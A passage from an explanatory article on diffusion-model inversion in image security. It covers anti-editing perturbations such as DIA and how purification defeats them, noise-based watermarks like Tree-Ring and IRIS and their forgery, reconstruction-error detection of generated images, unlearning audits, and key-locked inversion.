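where R generates a picture from the recovered noise.

Both objectives need a gradient through a long chain of network runs. To save memory, DIA stores only the latent after each step and reruns the steps one at a time. Some attacks on classifiers use essentially the same technique, called checkpointing. With ten DDIM steps in each direction and 20 updates, DIA needs 6 to 7 gigabytes of memory. DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per photograph and DIA-R about 110.

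A perfectly smooth noise predictor would give these methods little to exploit. In the one-number example, a single large step returns 78 per cent of any number, so changing the "photograph" from 1 to 1.05 raises the reconstruction error only from 0.220 to 0.231. Like attacks on classifiers, DIA needs patterns that change the real network's output disproportionately.

### Which edits does it stop?

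The DIA team protected the 700 photographs of PIE-Bench and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. Each protection could change a pixel value by at most 0.05, which is about 13 brightness levels out of 255 if values run from 0 to 1, or 6 if they run from −1 to 1. The table gives the CLIP score between the edited picture and the new prompt. A lower score means stronger protection.

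| Inversion | Editing method | No protection | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | DDIM | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM | MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| DDIM | Plug-and-Play | 26.1 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Null-text | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.6 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
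| Null-text | Proximal guidance | 24.8 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| Negative-prompt | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Negative-prompt | Proximal guidance | 25.2 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
| Direct | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

Both versions of DIA beat PhotoGuard and AdvDM in seven of the nine combinations, and they changed the photographs less. The typical change, calculated from the average PSNR, was about 2.5 brightness levels for DIA-R, 3.8 for DIA-PT, 4.7 for AdvDM and 5.2 for PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard may have been at a disadvantage, since it got 60 updates here and 200 in its original test.

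A CLIP score can stay high even if the picture is badly distorted, so the team also measured how much the background changed, since an edit should not affect it. Across the nine combinations, the background's average LPIPS was 0.09 without protection, 0.26 with PhotoGuard, 0.28 with AdvDM, 0.29 with DIA-R and 0.34 with DIA-PT.

No protection lowered the CLIP score in the two remaining combinations. DDIM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt loses much of the original even when the photograph is unprotected, so a high score there doesn't mean a useful edit. Direct inversion is a more serious problem for the protection, because its edits of protected photographs looked much like ordinary edits. It measures how far the reconstruction drifts from the inversion path and corrects for it.

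Results for the three inversion methods other than plain DDIM that were paired with Prompt-to-Prompt suggest that DIA-R protects less when the method corrects DDIM's error. DIA-R lowered the score by 10.4 points for negative-prompt inversion, which leaves that error in place, and by 3.3 for null-text inversion, which corrects much of it. The score did not fall with Direct inversion. DIA-R's objective depends largely on inversion being inexact. A reversible sampler such as EDICT would return the protected photograph whatever pattern it contained, apart from the autoencoder's error. An edit could still go wrong, but the nine combinations tested include no reversible sampler, so they don't show whether it would.

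The protection also weakens when the edit uses more, smaller steps. On 140 of the photographs, DIA-PT lowered the score of a plain DDIM edit by 4.9 points with 20 steps, 2.5 with 50 and 1.5 with 1,000. At 1,000 steps, it did only slightly better than PhotoGuard (a score of 24.2 against 24.4).

### Removing the pattern

The team then processed the protected photographs in various ways before editing them with plain DDIM. The table includes SDS, a method related to AdvDM that needs less computation because it avoids computing gradients through the noise predictor. Unprotected photographs scored 25.7.

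| Processing | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | SDS | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 23.7 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Cropping and resizing | 25.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| AdverseCleaner (a filter) | 25.4 | 24.7 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 24.6 |
| Random noise | 26.1 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
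| Noisy upscaling | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 25.6 |

The DIA team describes its method as robust to most of this processing, but JPEG compression at quality 70 removed nine tenths of DIA-PT's effect on the score and more than two thirds of DIA-R's. SDS did better than both under the same compression, and also under cropping, filtering and random noise. The team notes that SDS leaves a low-frequency pattern, which would help it survive. Larger changes can also survive compression better, but *DCT-Shield* (2025) points out that they make the photograph visibly noisy.

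Noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a diffusion model, nearly eliminated the differences between the five protections. All scores came within about 0.2 of the unprotected score. The upscaler itself may account for the remaining gap, but this is uncertain because the test did not include unprotected photographs processed in the same way.

Failed inversion can help someone remove the protection. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed in *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* that protected photographs have much larger reconstruction errors after DDIM inversion than clean ones, whichever part of the model the protection targets. Their purifier adjusts a photograph's latent until its reconstruction error is as low as a clean photograph's, then decodes the result. It removed much of the effect of five protections,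 including two designed to withstand purification, and worked even when the protector and the purifier used different versions of Stable Diffusion.

Zheng and colleagues did not test DIA, and they tested only whether someone could train a model on the purified portraits, not whether someone could edit them. But DIA-R is designed to increase the kind of error that this purifier reduces, so its perturbation might be easy to detect and remove in the same way.

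An editor may not need a special purifier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This defeated six varied protection schemes, including one that blocks inversion in GANs and Mist, which targets both the encoder and the noise predictor. They did not test PhotoGuard or DIA. For two of the schemes, they also included the denoiser in the search for a protective pattern, but the denoiser could still remove the pattern this produced.

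### Other models and video

A protection must also work on models its maker did not use. DIA computed its patterns on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where DIA-PT and DIA-R each lowered the score of a plain DDIM edit by about 2.2 points. DIA-PT lowered it by 0.6 points on version 2.0 and 1.1 on version 2.1, while DIA-R lowered it by 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. DIA-R therefore transfers fairly well between these related models.

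*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of someone turning a portrait into a video. Two of its three main test models use transformers, and the third, DynamiCrafter, uses a U-Net, the older design found in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Anti-I2V disturbs the network's internal layers rather than targeting inversion. It makes the later layers, which normally represent recognisable content, resemble an early one that contains almost none. It also pulls the internal responses towards those for an unrelated picture. The changes to the portrait affect its colour and low frequencies, and Vu and colleagues expected them to be harder to remove than ordinary pixel changes.

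Each test used 5,000 videos made from portraits of 1,000 people. The table shows how closely the faces in the videos matched the original portraits and how high the videos scored on an automatic measure of quality. Lower values mean stronger protection.

| Video model | Face match: no protection | AdvDM | Anti-I2V | Quality: no protection | AdvDM | Anti-I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
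| Open-Sora | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| DynamiCrafter | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Anti-I2V almost destroyed the U-Net model's videos. On the transformers, it made faces less recognisable than AdvDM did but hardly lowered quality any further. Patterns made for CogVideoX worked nearly as well on Open-Sora (a face match of 0.47) as patterns made for Open-Sora itself. They were much weaker on DynamiCrafter, where the face match was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for patterns made for DynamiCrafter.

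Vu and colleagues also processed protected portraits before animating them with CogVideoX, this time using 200 portraits:

| Processing | Face match | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| JPEG compression | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Impress (a purifier) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GrIDPure (a diffusion purifier) | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| DiffPure | 0.33 | 0.55 |

GrIDPure restored about half of the lost video quality but little of the likeness. DiffPure probably altered the faces itself, so the even lower face match after it isn't clear evidence of stronger protection. The face match for a version of Anti-I2V that changed ordinary pixel values started at 0.55 and also ended at 0.33 after DiffPure. Vu and colleagues did not purify unprotected portraits for comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from the protection and how much from DiffPure.

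Commercial editors are even harder to block, because the protector can't inspect them. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (*MIRAGE*, 2026) computed PhotoGuard patterns on an openly available FLUX model and sent 148 protected photographs to three commercial services. The two versions of PhotoGuard stopped 7 to 13 per cent of edits by GPT-Image-2, 5 to 11 per cent by Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and 2 per cent by Grok Imagine. These figures may overstate the protection, since an edit can fail for other reasons.

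Their own method tries to make the service's safety filter misclassify the photograph as sexually explicit, so that the service refuses to edit it, rather than trying to disrupt the editing model. This stopped 88 to 100 per cent of edits. But when someone used similar public recognition models to reverse the change to the photograph, the service refused between 6 and 11 per cent. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can avoid the filter altogether.

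### A fixed picture and changing tools

The protector has to choose one pattern before posting the photograph, without knowing which model, prompt or random seed an editor will use. Once someone has downloaded the file, the protector can't improve the protection on that copy. The editor can try several purifiers and check each result, or keep the file until a better model appears. Pleimling and colleagues found that newer and larger image generators were better at removing protection, so a photograph's protection may not last.

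Editing methods also change in ways that bypass a particular protection. FlowEdit never inverts the photograph, so DIA has no inversion path to disturb. *SteerFlow* (2026) notes that FlowEdit's results can vary a lot between random seeds, which gives someone using it more chances to get a convincing edit. FLUX.1 Kontext takes the photograph as an input alongside the text, and *Copying As Defense* (2026) develops a separate protection against models of this kind. Commercial services can change without notice, and Nasery and colleagues saw their success rate against Grok fluctuate considerably between early and mid-June 2026.

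Salman and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and concluded that protection would need help from the companies that build the models. They proposed that developers offer a protection service and train each new model to fail on photographs that carry the older patterns. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes GuardDoor, which similarly builds the protection into an encoder that the provider controls. Neither approach would stop someone from using an openly available model whose developer had not taken part.

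## What else in security depends on recovering the noise?

A company that runs an image generator can hide a pattern in the starting noise of every picture it makes. It can later check whether a picture came from its model by inverting the picture and looking for the pattern in the recovered noise. Researchers also use inversion to detect generated images that have no such pattern, to test whether something has actually been removed from a model, and to protect private images with a key.

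### Watermarks in the starting noise

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, introduced this kind of watermark. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which splits the noise into waves and gives each one a coefficient that records its strength and position. Tree-Ring marks a picture in three steps:

1. It draws random noise and computes the noise's Fourier coefficients.
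2. It replaces the coefficients of the lowest frequencies, which form a disc at the centre of the transform, with a secret pattern called the key.
3. It transforms the result back into noise and generates a picture from it with DDIM.

In the main version, the key is a set of rings around the centre, with one random value along each ring. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged. Wen and colleagues found that this largely holds for the recovered noise too. After they rotated pictures by 75 degrees, the detector ranked a marked picture above an unmarked one 94 per cent of the time. With a key that had no rings, it did so 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

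To check a picture, the detector inverts it with an empty prompt and compares the recovered coefficients y_i with the key k_i:

η = (1/σ²) · Σ |k_i − y_i|²

Here σ² is the average of |y_i|², and the sum covers the disc. A low score means a close match. Wen and colleagues assume that the coefficients recovered from an unmarked picture follow a bell curve, as random noise does. The score then follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a score this low by chance. The detector reports a watermark if this probability is below a chosen limit.

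The detector usually doesn't know the prompt, guidance strength or number of steps behind a picture, so it recovers the noise only roughly. A rough recovery is enough because the detector only has to decide whether hundreds of coefficients resemble the key. Suppose the disc holds 300 coefficients, and inversion adds an independent random error to each that is typically as large as the key's own value. A marked picture would score about 150, while an unmarked picture with coefficients of the same overall size would score about 450, give or take 35, so the mark would still be easy to detect.

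In tests with Stable Diffusion 2, the detector found every mark in undamaged pictures at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unmarked pictures. Its average detection rate across undamaged pictures and six kinds of damage, including compression, blur and cropping, was 69 per cent. The best of three older watermarking methods, which alter a finished picture, reached 45 per cent. Detection also remained reliable at a guidance strength of 18, well above the usual setting.

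Tree-Ring is less suited to showing *which* user made a picture. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites evidence that Tree-Ring's detector does not reliably tell different keys apart, which means only a few keys can be used at once.

Gaussian Shading hides a message instead of a ring. It turns a string of secret bits into noise that still follows the usual bell curve, and the detector counts how many bits it reads back correctly. Guessing would get half of them right. *IRIS* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method and found that 57 per cent was enough to count as a match with 1 per cent false alarms, so this detector also tolerates a poor inversion.

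### Can such a mark prove where a picture came from?

*Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (Jain, Kobayashi et al., 2025) showed that an attacker with one watermarked picture can remove Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks or forge them on unrelated pictures.

The presence or absence of such a mark therefore doesn't prove whether the company's model made a picture. Someone could add the mark to a harmful picture to make the company appear responsible, or to a genuine photograph to make it look generated and discredit it. These marks can still help sort large numbers of pictures when nobody has a reason to cheat, but they are weak evidence in a dispute.

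A stricter threshold would not solve the problem. *SemBind* (2026) explains that ordinary damage and forgery both show up as errors in the recovered noise, so a detector that tolerates compression also tolerates many forgeries. The same tolerance is what makes approximate inversion good enough for detection.

Newer designs add information that a forger lacks. *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties both generation and verification to a secret matrix, which reduced the success rate of forgeries from 100 to 28 per cent. Others tie the mark to the picture's content, so it no longer matches if someone moves it to a different picture.

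IRIS, a method by Feng and colleagues, first generates the picture without a watermark. It uses CLIP to describe the content, turns the description into a 24-bit code with a secret key, and derives a ring from the code. It then repeats the last 10 of the 50 denoising steps and blends the ring in. To verify a picture, the detector recomputes the code from the picture's content and looks for the matching ring.

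Feng and colleagues compared four watermarks on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows how often each detector accepted forgeries, both newly generated and based on existing photographs, and how often it missed a genuine watermark after someone had added a little noise to the picture and denoised it.

| Watermark | New pictures accepted (%) | Photographs accepted (%) | Genuine marks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
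| Tree-Ring | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SEAL | 70 | 1 | 29 |
| IRIS | 1 | 1 | 3 |

SEAL also ties its mark to content, but it uses a caption of a preliminary picture. Many different pictures fit the same caption, which helps explain its weaker result.

IRIS has to accept some changes to the code, because compression or blur can flip a few bits. With its published settings, the detector would accept about 1 in 7,000 possible codes for a given mark. Feng and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for a different picture with an acceptable code. They also assume that attackers never see the detector's scores or decisions, which would be hard to guarantee for a public checking service.

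Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, developed Tripwire-WM, which reports forgeries as well as rejecting them. Each number in the starting noise has a sign and a size, and two recent watermarks, PRC and Gaussian Shading++, write only to the signs. Tripwire-WM keeps one of these marks in the signs and uses the sizes to store a description of the picture:

1. It generates a draft picture, which a trained network summarises as a 128-bit fingerprint.
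2. It writes the fingerprint into the sizes, with a lot of repetition to protect against errors. A 0 leaves a size unchanged, and a 1 swaps it for the size at the opposite rank. For example, 0.13 is larger than 10 per cent of sizes, so it becomes 1.64, which is larger than 90 per cent.
3. It generates the final picture from the same signs, the new sizes and the same prompt.

The swaps leave the overall distribution of sizes unchanged, and a secret random mask hides the fingerprint, so nobody without the key should be able to detect it. The detector reads the fingerprint from the recovered noise, compares it with one computed from the picture, and reports a forgery if the two don't match. They should differ in a forged picture, because it carries the fingerprint of the genuine picture whose mark the forger took.

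Yihan Wang and colleagues tested watermarks against forgers who had the owner's diffusion model. With prompts from a standard set of photo captions, PRC and Gaussian Shading++ accepted 96 to 97 per cent of newly generated forgeries when used without added protection. Adding SemBind reduced this to between 17 and 46 per cent. Tripwire-WM accepted less than 2 per cent and reported about 94 per cent as forgeries. It still accepted at least 99 per cent of undamaged genuine pictures, and raised false alarms on at most 1 per cent of genuine pictures after compression, blur and other processing.

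The protection was weaker on a second set of prompts, where Tripwire-WM accepted 11 to 13 per cent of the forgeries. Most of the accepted forgeries showed something similar to the picture that supplied the mark, so a forger who wants only a modest change has a better chance. It accepted none of the forgeries based on existing photographs, but each of these tests used only 100 pictures, so the true acceptance rate could be up to about 3 per cent. The method also roughly doubles generation time, and its owner must keep the fingerprint network secret.

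Even an unforgeable watermark would identify only pictures from generators that add it. Someone who runs an openly available model can leave it out.

### Detecting generated images by rebuilding them

Another approach is to look for traces that a model leaves without its operator's help. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) is based on the assumption that a diffusion model can rebuild a generated image more accurately than a photograph. A generated image is one that such models can produce, whereas a photograph may not be, and so may change when the model rebuilds it.

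DIRE, short for diffusion reconstruction error, inverts an image x in 20 DDIM steps, denoises the recovered noise and takes the difference at every pixel:

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

Here I is inversion and R is reconstruction. A classifier learns to tell real from generated images by looking at these difference maps.

In early tests, Zhendong Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on bedroom pictures from one diffusion model and tested it on bedroom pictures from eight. Its average accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 87 to 92 per cent for three detectors trained on the pictures themselves. It did almost as well when trained on GAN pictures instead, and compressing the test images did not reduce its performance.

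*AEROBLADE* (2024) found a possible reason for these scores. In the published test data, the difference maps of real images were JPEG files and those of generated images were PNG files. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that PNG does not, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the file format instead of the reconstruction error. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) again measured an accuracy of about 99 per cent for DIRE on pictures from several of the same older generators, but accuracy alone can't show what the classifier relied on.

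A difference in file format also affects other tests. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined GenImage, a popular collection in which the real images are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG. Heavy compression appeared to improve detection by reconstruction error because the real images, already JPEG files, initially suffered less from it. Correcting for the format removed this apparent benefit, but performance still varied greatly between generators.

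The assumption also fails for some generators. *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1 to rebuild pictures from two other generators, ADM and BigGAN, and found larger errors than for real photographs. A model that rebuilds its own pictures well may not rebuild another model's pictures well. *GenShield* (2026) reports that DIRE was accurate on pictures from ADM and similar models but much less accurate on others.

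Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested detectors on pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. They saved every picture as a JPEG so that detectors couldn't use the file format to tell real pictures from generated ones. Fifteen published detectors, used as released, scored between 39 and 55 per cent on a set in which half the pictures were real. Eleven of them called almost everything real, correctly identifying more than 90 per cent of the real pictures but at most 12 per cent of the generated ones. DIRE was not among the fifteen, so this is only indirect evidence about how it would perform on new generators.

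Training on a small part of the new collection helped a great deal. Ding and colleagues' detector, which does not use inversion, reached 88.5 per cent, and two older detectors reached 87.1 per cent after retraining. But the training pictures came from the same 26 generators as the test pictures, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would work on pictures from future generators.

An accuracy of 88.5 per cent is also too low to settle whether a particular picture was generated. The new detector wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of real pictures. If 100 of 1,000 pictures on a website were generated, it would catch about 87 of them but also flag about 93 of the 900 real ones, so more than half of the pictures it flagged would be real.

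### Auditing a model that has "unlearned" something

Developers sometimes modify an image generator so that it no longer produces a certain person, artistic style or kind of explicit picture. They usually test the change by prompting for that subject. If the prompt no longer works, the model may have lost the ability to draw the subject, or it may only have lost the connection between the words and the picture.

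In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use inversion to test whether a modified model has lost its visual knowledge of an erased subject or only the link between that subject and the text. The auditor takes an existing picture of the subject, recovers its noise, and checks whether the model can rebuild the picture from that noise without any text. They found that the visual knowledge often remained across twelve erasure methods, and they conclude that current methods often hide a subject by cutting its link to the text.

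A successful reconstruction does not by itself show that a model has learned the subject. Xiang and colleagues found that an unrestricted search could reconstruct the subject even with a randomly initialised network, which had learned nothing about it. Such a search can find noise that reproduces one picture without following a path the model would normally take. TINA+ therefore penalises paths on which the latent's values become much smaller than the noise schedule predicts. This makes false positives less likely, but the audit still depends on how well the penalty separates learned knowledge from artefacts of the search.

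The audit also requires a picture of the subject and full access to the model, so a positive result doesn't mean an ordinary user could get the model to draw the subject on request. The audit matters most for openly available models, whose users can inspect and modify them, and for developers who claim to have removed the knowledge itself.

### Locking a private image with a key

If someone inverts a private photograph with a public model and stores the recovered noise, anyone who obtains that noise can use the same model to rebuild the photograph. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images*, prevent this by adding secret noise during inversion. They use BELM, the reversible sampler that computes each image from two others. With evenly spaced noise levels and the rescaled images y_t, the inversion step becomes

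y_{t+1} = y_{t−1} + 2h · (ε(x_t, t) + δ_t)

where h is the spacing and δ_t is random-looking noise computed from a secret key. Someone with the right key can compute the same δ_t and subtract it at every step, which returns the original latent apart from rounding errors. With a wrong key, small errors grow from step to step until the picture is unrecognisable. The sensitivity to disturbances that makes some reversible samplers unreliable for editing is useful here.

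The key adds less than 5 per cent to the computation needed for ordinary inversion. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that if an attacker chooses two pictures and receives one of them in locked form, the attacker can't identify it appreciably better than by guessing. The proof relies on assumptions about the diffusion model, including that its errors grow exponentially after a certain step. Researchers have observed such growth in experiments, but that is weaker support than standard encryption has from the long-studied problems behind it. Standard encryption can already protect a stored image or its noise as an ordinary file.
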